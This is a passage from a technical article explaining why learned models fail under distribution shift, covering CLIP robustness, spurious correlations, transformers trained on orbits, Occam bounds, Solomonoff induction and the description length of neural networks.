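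That left the choice of images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC dataset, without any text. They then trained it to classify images using 1.7 million labels, which they obtained by searching the captions for ImageNet class names.

| Training on YFCC | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
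| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two methods had similar effective robustness, and networks trained on YFCC were consistently more robust than those trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues conclude that more diverse training images account for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Captions help indirectly, because they let people assemble a diverse collection without labelling it by hand.

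These networks were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP models, so the conclusion involves some extrapolation. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Fang and colleagues also cite a finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrower task reduces its effective robustness almost steadily, which fits their account.

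CLIP's advantage doesn't come from a richer model family, since OpenAI's researchers found that architecture and size made no difference to its effective robustness. Two networks can have the same accuracy on ImageNet and differ by 6 points on the rebuilt set, so data like ImageNet's don't fully determine how a network will do on the rebuilt set, and broader data help to determine it. This problem is closer to underspecification than to approximation error.

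### Why larger networks did worse on rare groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a case in which enlarging the model family makes predictions worse. In one of their two tasks, a network classifies the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background is a *spurious* feature, meaning that it predicts the label but isn't what the label describes. In the other task, a network classifies celebrities as blond or not blond, and hair colour is correlated with gender.

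They split the examples into four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded the error in the group where it was highest. During training, they weighted the examples so that each group had the same total influence.

| Data | Best small model, worst-group error | Models that fit every training example, worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
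| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew. The groups with the highest error were blond men and waterbirds on land, the rarest groups in the training data.

This experiment shows that enlarging a network can undo the benefit of weighting, much as Byrd and Lipton's weights lost their effect once networks fitted all their training examples. It doesn't show that larger networks are worse under ordinary training, because worst-group error without the weights was high at every size.

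The simulation has 3,000 training examples with two kinds of features. The *core* features depend on the label but are so noisy that the best rule based on them alone misclassifies about 16 percent of examples. The *spurious* features almost perfectly reveal an attribute that matches the label in 90 percent of examples.

A model large enough to fit every example must memorize those that its general rule gets wrong. That means about 480 examples for a rule based on core features, but only 300 for one based on spurious features. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule that leaves less to memorize. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, and the weights make the 300 minority examples count as much as the other 2,700, so it has to use the core features.

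If the attribute matches the label only half the time, a model that relies on it still has 1,500 examples to memorize. In that version of the simulation, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error.

The failure on the bird photographs is probably due to underspecification. A landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so changing the mix of backgrounds doesn't change any photograph's correct label. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a large network should be able to use the small network's rule and memorize the examples that the rule gets wrong.

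In the simulation, the relation between input and output changes too. Because the core features are noisy, the spurious ones carry information about the label. Suppose an input's core features favour the label +1 by odds of 2.7 to 1, while its spurious features point to −1. The true probability of +1 is then 23 percent in the training population, but 73 percent in a population where all four groups are equally common. A perfect model of the training population would therefore predict −1 for this input, which is the less likely label after the change.

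*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on inputs like the training data. A developer who selects models by that loss may therefore favour ones that rely on the spurious feature.

Sagawa and colleagues found that it helps to discard examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. A large model trained on what remained, less than 5 percent of the data, did about as well, both on average and in its worst group, as a small model trained on all the data. Discarding examples removes the spurious rule's advantage, which is that it leaves fewer exceptions to memorize. Weighting preserves this advantage because it keeps every majority example.

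Average accuracy can hide such failures almost completely. If a group makes up 1 percent of the test set, an error rate of 60 percent in that group adds only 0.6 points to the average error. But average accuracy doesn't always hide a failing group. In one test, Miller and colleagues evaluated 162 models on satellite images from later years than the training data. The models' ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world well, with an $R^2$ of 0.984.

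### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

A model can also predict well without learning the rule that generates the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones.

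The model predicted the orbits of new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the network could easily learn to apply Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

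where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They trained the network further on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions at the other points were poor.

In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then searched for a formula that would reproduce its predictions on each of five samples. The five formulas were all different and wrong. One made the force proportional to $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ and another to $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple nearest-neighbour method that used the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

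Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned a collection of special-purpose rules. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on game records almost always predicted legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. The original training still helped with other tasks. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves identified the player with more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without that training.

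The orbit experiment mostly concerns underspecification, because many different computations give the same orbits. Approximation error is unlikely to be the problem for the orbits themselves, which the network predicted almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't test covariate shift, since it changes the required output from a position to a force.

The force test is complicated because a light planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbit alone can't determine the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding two true force values from every test system to the training data. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so each planet's mass cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the formula they recovered was still wrong.

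### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the original network failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, but they attribute this to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and given each bin its own random starting representation, so at first the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the bins. A circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation, which makes it hard to compute distances and the force that depends on them.

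They gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For each version, they tested how well a linear formula could recover the gravitational force or the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
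|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 past positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Given only two, it seems to compute a force, as Newton would. The version with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Both methods work for a single planet around a star. If a second heavy body disturbed the orbit, the path would no longer be an ellipse, but Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian version to work better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

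Restricting the network to two positions almost forces this result. In a simulation with short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+a(t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $r(t)$ is now the position and $a(t)$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only $r(t)$ and $r(t-\Delta t)$ can't predict accurately without working out the acceleration in some form.

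It can do so only because every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass. The same restriction would probably not work in the original experiment, where the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun, because two positions of a planet reveal its velocity but not how strongly the star pulls on it. Liu and colleagues also didn't repeat the force test. A linear formula may recover the force from a network's internal activity even if the network wouldn't use the force in a new task, a limitation of such methods that Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out.

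Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor.

Newton's law was certainly in the training text of all three models, so they failed to identify it as relevant or to carry out the calculation. A prompt that identified the numbers as forces might have given a different result. Five solar systems are also too few to support a general conclusion about these models or later ones.

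### What counts as a shift on web-scale data?

Covariate shift is a difference between two input distributions, and for large models it's often unclear what those distributions are. Recht and colleagues wrote that researchers typically lack a precise definition of either one, even for ImageNet, whose creators documented their procedure carefully.

The terms "before" and "after" the shift only partly fit CLIP. The usual calculation of effective robustness treats ImageNet as the familiar distribution and, for example, sketches as the new one. This is accurate for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a collection of web images whose distribution differs from both test sets'. Because that collection is private, outsiders can't calculate the density ratio.

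Suppose that one in a thousand of CLIP's 400 million training images is a sketch. A test set of only sketches then has a density ratio of 1,000. The training data would still include 400,000 sketches, probably enough for the model to learn a lot about them, so the estimation error for sketches could be modest. However, misspecification amplification could multiply a small average approximation error by up to 1,000.

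A shift in inputs is even harder to define for text. Almost every long prompt is a new sequence of words, so checking for exact matches doesn't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A useful definition has to specify which properties matter, such as the language, the subject or the type of reasoning. Researchers who choose different properties can disagree about whether the same test involves a shift.

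The correct answers can change as well. "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different answer after an election, and unless the date is part of the input, this is a change in the relation between input and output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2025, uses "distribution shift" broadly enough to cover such cases. The remedies it discusses for such shift include fine-tuning on new knowledge, editing a model directly, and methods for coping with unfamiliar inputs.

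Language models have a similar mismatch between training and use. A model learns to predict web text, but a user who asks a question usually wants the correct answer. A perfect model of web text would repeat a popular misconception about as often as web pages do. The user would count this as a mistake, even though the model family contains the training distribution and training has found it.

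## How much of a universal family can finite data single out?

The set of all computer programs is the largest family that researchers have proposed as a remedy for misspecification. It contains the lines, kernel predictors and neural networks of the earlier sections, since a computer can run all of them. But a finite sample can reliably single out only programs that are short compared with the sample. If the true program is much longer, a short one may come close to it on the training inputs and still fail when the input distribution shifts.

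### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine, much as a laptop can run any program. The description serves as the program and is a string of bits, so every program has a length.

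The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them, which takes about 3,300 bits.

Most strings, like the random digits, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No general method can compute $K(x)$, because no method can always tell whether a program will ever finish.

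In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives a program of $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The programs are written so that no complete program is the beginning of another. A series of coin tosses can then produce at most one of them, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and twenty extra bits divide it by about a million.

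### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner has $n$ independent labelled examples and finds a program of $L$ bits that labels all of them correctly. The *Occam bound* limits how often that program will be wrong on new examples from the same distribution.

A program that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs gets $n$ random examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Now choose

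$$\varepsilon=\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which makes $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to $2^{-L}\delta$. The chance that *any* program with an error above its own $\varepsilon$ fits all the examples is at most the sum of these terms over all programs. Since the weights $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1, the sum is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $L$-bit program that fits all the examples has an error of at most $(L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$.

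With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the bound limits the error of a 1,000-bit program to about 7 percent. For a million-bit program, the bound stays above 100 percent until $n$ is nearly 700,000, and lowering it to 10 percent takes about 7 million examples.

Under covariate shift with a density ratio of up to 20, the 1,000-bit program needs 200,000 examples instead of 10,000 for the same guarantee of 7 percent.

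This is only an upper bound. A million-bit program can be accurate after far fewer examples, for example if most of its bits handle rare inputs. So a program's length alone doesn't show that a sample is too small.

### What n labels cannot determine

A counting argument limits how far finite data can narrow down a universal family. Suppose the true rule is an arbitrary table that lists a 0 or a 1 for each of a million possible inputs. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such tables, but only $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ binary labels. With fewer than a million labels, more than one table always fits, and no learning method can determine from the data which of them is true.

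If the inputs are equally common and arrive at random, a million examples will include repeats and miss about 37 percent of the table. A learner can only guess on those inputs, so its error averages 18 percent over all possible tables. Bringing the average down to 10 percent takes about 1.6 million examples. The Occam bound gives about 7 million, which overestimates the number needed for this kind of rule by a factor of about four.

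*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) makes the same point about predicting a sequence of bits, where the predictor can learn at most one bit about the source from each step.

The counting argument doesn't apply to every long program. If the true program consists of a 1,000-bit rule and a very long list of exceptions that together affect 1 percent of inputs, a learner can find the rule long before it has seen most of the exceptions. Its error rate will then be at most about 1 percent.

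### A short approximation against a long truth

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation*, worked out when a learner should accept such an approximation. Their method treats learning as sending the data to someone in as few bits as possible. As *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains, the sender first transmits a probability distribution $p$ and then the data in a code built for $p$. The total length of this *two-part code* is

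$$L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2\frac1{p(x_i)},$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $p$. The second part is the log loss in bits. The learner chooses the distribution with the shortest total, a method called *minimum description length*.

Compared with a code built for the true distribution $q$, a distribution $p$ costs on average

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\frac{L(p)}{n}$$

extra bits per observation. Barron and Cover called the smallest value of this sum over all candidates the *index of resolvability*, and proved that it controls how far the learner's choice is from the truth. Their theorem measures that distance by a weaker standard than Kullback-Leibler divergence. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* gives a sharper version and recommends a heavier penalty on $L(p)$, which makes the method more stable. The true distribution doesn't have to be among the candidates, as the statement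 of the theorem in *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) makes clear.

Suppose the true program is a million bits long, and a 1,000-bit program approximates it with an excess loss of 0.01 bits per observation. The true program takes 999,000 more bits to describe but encodes each observation in 0.01 fewer bits, so it gives a shorter total description only after about 100 million observations. If a 10,000-bit program has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits per observation, the true program needs about 990 million observations to give the shortest total description.

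| Observations | Extra bits per observation, 1,000-bit program | 10,000-bit program | True program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.101 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 10 billion | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The learner moves from the first program to the second at about a million observations, and from the second to the truth at about a billion. It never predicts badly on data like the training data, and with a million observations it loses about a hundredth of a bit per observation.

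### Does a long truth bring misspecification back?

Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that if the true model needs too long a description for finite data to single it out, the learner would be "back to the mis-specified regime".

A learner may have to settle for a false program even when it has enough data to write down the true one. In the table, a learner with 10 million observations still chooses an approximation when the true program is a million bits long.

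However, learning does not stop at a fixed program length. Whether the learner chooses a longer program depends on how much each extra bit of program saves in encoding the data. If the best short program lost 10 bits per observation instead of 0.01, the learner would choose the true program after about 100,000 observations. The learner's choice also gets better as the data grow, unlike a straight line fitted to a parabola. In this respect the learner is more like a kernel method, whose effective family grows with the sample.

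The 2016 warning seems too mild under covariate shift. Suppose only the 1,000-bit program and the truth are available, and the short program's average loss of 0.01 bits comes entirely from 1 percent of the training inputs. The outcome on those inputs is certain, but the short program gives it a probability of one half and so loses one bit each time. Over 10 million observations, which include 100,000 such inputs, the true program would save 100,000 bits but take 999,000 more bits to describe, so the learner keeps the short one. If all test inputs then come from that 1 percent, the learner does no better than guessing.

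Importance weighting would give each of those 100,000 examples a weight of 100, which would make the longer program appear better. But if the missing 999,000 bits are an arbitrary table, 100,000 binary labels can't determine them, so the learner couldn't reliably choose the right long program.

The problem is worse for situations that never occur in training. Bits that describe them make a program longer without shortening the encoding of the training data. Suppose one program gives the right stopping distances at every speed, and a shorter one gives the right distances only up to 60 km/h. If the recordings all come from town driving below that speed, the learner will choose the shorter program however many recordings there are, even if the correct program is well within the length it can learn.

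### Solomonoff's prediction bound

Solomonoff's own method combines the predictions of many programs instead of choosing one. It predicts each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine prints a string starting with $x$ when coin tosses supply its program. After $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. This calculation excludes programs that have contradicted the data and weights each of the rest by its probability under the coin tosses.

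Suppose the sequence comes from a *computable source* $\mu$, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next bit from the bits before it. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that, apart from a small constant that depends on how one defines $M$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

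where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. Chernov and colleagues add up the errors for both possible bits, which doubles the bound.

The proof uses the fact that the source $\mu$ is one of the distributions mixed in $M$, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. The total log loss of $M$ can therefore exceed that of $\mu$ by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln2$ nats. The expected excess at each step is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two outcomes is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities when measured in nats.

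For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, on average the squared errors over an infinite sequence add up to at most 347, and the prediction is off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times. If the source is deterministic, the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of one half or more at no more than about 1,000 steps, because each of these steps adds at least one bit to a total log loss of at most about 1,000 bits.

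### When the source changes

The theorem does not require observations to be independent or the source to stay the same. If cars travel at town speeds for the first million recordings and at motorway speeds afterwards, one program can describe both phases and when the change happens. $K(\mu)$ includes the bits needed to describe the change.

But the bound limits only the total error, and all the errors may come after the sequence changes. Chernov and colleagues give the example of $l$ zeros followed by ones forever. After the zeros, the probability that $M$ gives to a one is $2^{-K(l)}$, up to a constant factor. If $l$ is a typical seven-digit number, $K(l)$ is more than 20 bits, so $M$ wrongly predicts another zero at odds of roughly a million to one. They say that because the family is so large, no useful guarantee is possible for the prediction at any particular moment.

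They also proved a bound on future errors. After the predictor has seen a string $x$ of length $l$, the expected sum of the errors still to come is at most

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already knows $x$. Suppose the observations are copies of one random colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, because it takes that many bits to describe the picture. After the first copy, $K(\mu\mid x)$ is close to zero, and the new bound allows only a few. If the past contains little information about the future, on the other hand, the bound after a million observations may be almost as weak as at the start.

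A similar guarantee holds for labels. An ideal learner could predict each label by a weighted majority vote over every program that maps inputs to labels. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, which starts at no more than 1, while a correct program of $L$ bits always keeps its weight of $2^{-L}$. The learner therefore makes at most $L$ mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

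This requires the learner to see the correct label after each answer. In Ben-David's example of the hundredth decimal digit, the correct rule is a short program. With feedback, the learner would find the rule after a few mistakes, but without feedback it could get every test input wrong. Most discussions of covariate shift assume the learner gets no labels after training.

The mistake bound also requires predicting by a vote among the programs. Someone who instead always uses the shortest program that fits may rule out only one program with each mistake. Chernov and colleagues note that this can make the bound exponentially worse. For a 20-bit rule, that would mean up to about a million mistakes instead of 20. The Occam bound covers single programs, but only because it assumes the examples are independent and come from one distribution.

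Solomonoff's predictor has a harder task than the learner that models only labels, because it must also predict the inputs. If the speeds of cars follow a complicated pattern and stopping distance depends on speed in a simple way, the bound on all errors is large because of the pattern in the speeds. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study the errors on the predictable bits alone in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026). These errors tend to zero, but for some computable patterns their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, though the paper's general bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. The bound grows only polynomially when a computable function determines the label from everything before it and the program for that function runs within a fixed time limit.

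### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. If a 1,000-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, those programs become at most 1,000 bits longer on the first machine. With 10,000 examples, that could raise the Occam bound on error from 7 to 14 percent for a 1,000-bit program, but it would hardly change the bound for a million-bit program.

But the translator can be arbitrarily long. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complicated, some universal machine can print it from a one-bit program. They call this a philosophical nuisance, because such a machine would need the string built into it. They suggest using "natural" machines, which have short translators to and from other natural machines. They admit, though, that this requires agreeing on a starting machine, and that looking for the most natural one is circular.

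The theorems hold for every universal machine, and according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of machine. Sterkenburg (2026) replies in *Solomonoff induction* that two versions of the method built on different machines can disagree forever on some sequences.

This matters most for inputs outside the training range. Two programs that agree on everything observed keep the ratio of weights they had before the first observation. If one continues the parabola beyond 2 and the other turns flat there, the choice of machine determines which has more weight, and more data from $[0,2]$ can't change that. Penalties on polynomials had the same weakness, since the result depended on how one wrote the polynomials.

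Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The proof of Solomonoff's bound requires each source to have positive weight, but the weights need not reflect simplicity. With other weights, the bound would depend on them instead of on program lengths. Favoring short programs gives a better bound if the true source has a short program, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it does.

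### No computer can run the method

Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and no computable predictor can replace it completely. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we calculate the probability the predictor gives to a 1, and make the next bit a 0 if that probability is above one half and a 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, yet the sequence is computable because this procedure computes it.

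Any learner that runs on a computer fails on some computable source. This includes learners intended to consider all programs, so their predictions are no more universal than a neural network's.

One can still approximate Solomonoff's predictor by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Longer time limits bring the result closer to the ideal, but nobody can calculate how close it is. Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes a thousand times longer counts as about ten bits longer. Limits on length and time make the search finite but not practical, since there are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits alone. Practical methods therefore search much smaller families, such as the patterns that file compressors look for.

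Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a "gold standard". They compare it with perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game. Nobody can do that, but programs that searched a small part of the game tree beat the world champion.

Sterkenburg is sceptical of the advice to approximate Solomonoff's method. With a suitable choice of machine and limits, any computable method counts as an approximation to it, so the advice rules nothing out. Any approximation that a computer can run also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, which is success on every computable source.

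Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the usual replies to two objections conflict. One objection is that Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of universal machine, to which defenders reply that versions using different machines agree in the long run when the data source is computable. The other is that Solomonoff prediction isn't computable, to which they reply that computable approximations are good enough. But these approximations don't always agree in the long run, so a defender can't give both replies.

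### If the world is not computable

Solomonoff's bound assumes that the data come from a computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, because every physical theory in use consists of precise rules that a machine with access to random numbers could follow. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable.

Part of the guarantee holds even without assuming that the world is computable. The bound $M(x)\ge2^{-L}p(x)$ holds for any computable predictor $p$ of $L$ bits and any string $x$, whatever produced the string, so the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that of $p$ by at most $L$ bits on every sequence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, conclude that the method only has to assume that the predictors it is compared with are computable.

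For example, a coin might land heads with a probability that no program can calculate. Rathmanner and Hutter show that this hardly matters, because computable probabilities come arbitrarily close to any such value, and a simple computable method learns the coin's bias from past tosses. $M$ predicts nearly as well as that method.

But a well-specified family provides more than a low loss relative to other predictors. If every computable predictor does badly, $M$ may do badly too. Demski and Garrabrant list further failures that can occur when no member of the family is true: probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of averages or hidden variables may be badly wrong, and the posterior may never converge.

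A simple example of the last failure is a fair coin and a family of only two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. As the tosses continue, the excess of heads over tails wanders without limit in both directions, so the learner becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. Solomonoff's family contains the fair coin, so it avoids this case, but nobody has shown that it avoids all such cases in an uncomputable world.

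The comparison with other predictors also covers only the observed sequence. If the learner gets no feedback after a shift, a small total loss before the shift doesn't limit the loss after it.

### A learner inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant raise another objection, which applies whether or not the world is computable. They object to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions. AIXI is outside its environment and much larger than it, since AIXI considers every possible environment in full detail. A real learner is a small part of the world, so an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the learner, leaving the learner no room for anything else.

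Self-reference can even make a correct model impossible. In one example, someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Every map will therefore be wrong, even if the mapmaker can choose from a larger family of maps.

The same difficulty arises when learners try to predict each other. Game theorists say that a learner's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the way the other players behave. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, each player wants to predict the other and avoid being predicted. If each simulates the other, the simulations never end. So a family of ordinary programs may not contain the players that use it.

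One theoretical solution is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random, like a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with probability 1/3. Demski and Garrabrant call this a very general solution and cite Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, for the details. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to a version of Solomonoff's method whose family includes worlds containing agents that use the same method.

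These results show that a family can contain its own users without contradiction. But agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited computing power, so they are too large to fit into the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a smaller learner might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, and still be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Its family would contain the truth, and the data might even have singled it out, but the learner couldn't calculate the predictions exactly.

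## Do trained neural networks have short descriptions?

Nobody can search through all programs, but training a neural network does find one, and we can ask how long it is. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) lists an image classifier that takes more than 428 million bits to write out at 32 bits per weight. For a program that long, trained on the 50,000 labelled photographs of CIFAR-10, the Occam bound limits the error on new photographs to about 590,000 percent, which rules out nothing. The network's actual error was about 7 percent.

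But the same program can have many descriptions, and the bound holds for any code chosen before seeing the data. If the trained network also has a short description under such a code, the bound might explain why the network predicts well.

The architecture alone can't guarantee a short description. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the training photographs random labels, and standard networks still fitted the labels perfectly with the same training settings. The networks' error on new photographs was 90 percent, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

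A network that has fitted random labels must have a long description, because random labels, like most strings, are almost incompressible. Blier and Ollivier show that such labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes take nearly 166,000 bits. Anyone who has the photographs and the network can recover the labels, so the network's description must be about that long too. The Occam bound is then about 230 percent, which correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on the true labels could have a much shorter description, even with the same number of weights.

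### Compressing the weights

The direct way to get a short description of a network is to train it and then store its weights in fewer bits. *Quantization* rounds each weight to one of a few values. With four possible values, a weight takes 2 bits instead of 16 or 32.

Another method restricts training from the start. It sets the weights to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains random starting weights, $P$ is a large random matrix, and $w$ is a short list of numbers. Training changes only $w$. A computer can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a random seed, so the description consists of the seed, $w$ and a few lines of code. In results that Blier and Ollivier cite, 2,900 numbers were enough for 70 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, they take 92,800 bits, fewer than the labels themselves. Compression methods designed for running accurate networks on phones still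 needed more than 14 million bits.

### Prequential coding

*Prequential coding* measures description length without storing any weights. The learner predicts each label before training on it, and the cost is the log loss of that prediction in bits:

$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the predictor after training on the first $i-1$ examples.

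This sum is the length of a real code. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the photographs, the same untrained network and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it. The networks are still identical, so they can use them for the second label, and so on. At the end the receiver has all the labels and the trained network, without the sender having sent any weights.

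For a small example, suppose each label records whether a car stopped before a line, and every car did. After $k$ cars, the learner gives the next one a probability of $(k+1)/(k+2)$ of stopping in time. For the first seven cars the probabilities are

$$\tfrac12,\ \tfrac23,\ \tfrac34,\ \tfrac45,\ \tfrac56,\ \tfrac67,\ \tfrac78,$$

and their product is 1/8, so the seven labels cost 3 bits in total. The fully trained learner gives each car a probability of 8/9, and encoding the same labels with it would cost only 1.2 bits. The difference of 1.8 bits is an estimate of how much information the learner took from the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this estimate as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. For 1,023 cars the labels cost 10 bits and the estimate is 8.6 bits, so with 146 times as much data the description is less than five times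 as long.

Blier and Ollivier applied prequential coding to CIFAR-10, retraining the network after each block of examples instead of after each label.

| Description | Size in bits | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without any model | 166,000 | – |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 92,800 | 70% |
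| Prequential code | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The three rows for weights don't even include the bits needed to encode the labels, but the prequential total does. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the prequential code used 4,100 bits for the labels instead of 199,000. With random labels, it saves no bits on average, because memorizing old labels doesn't help to predict new ones.

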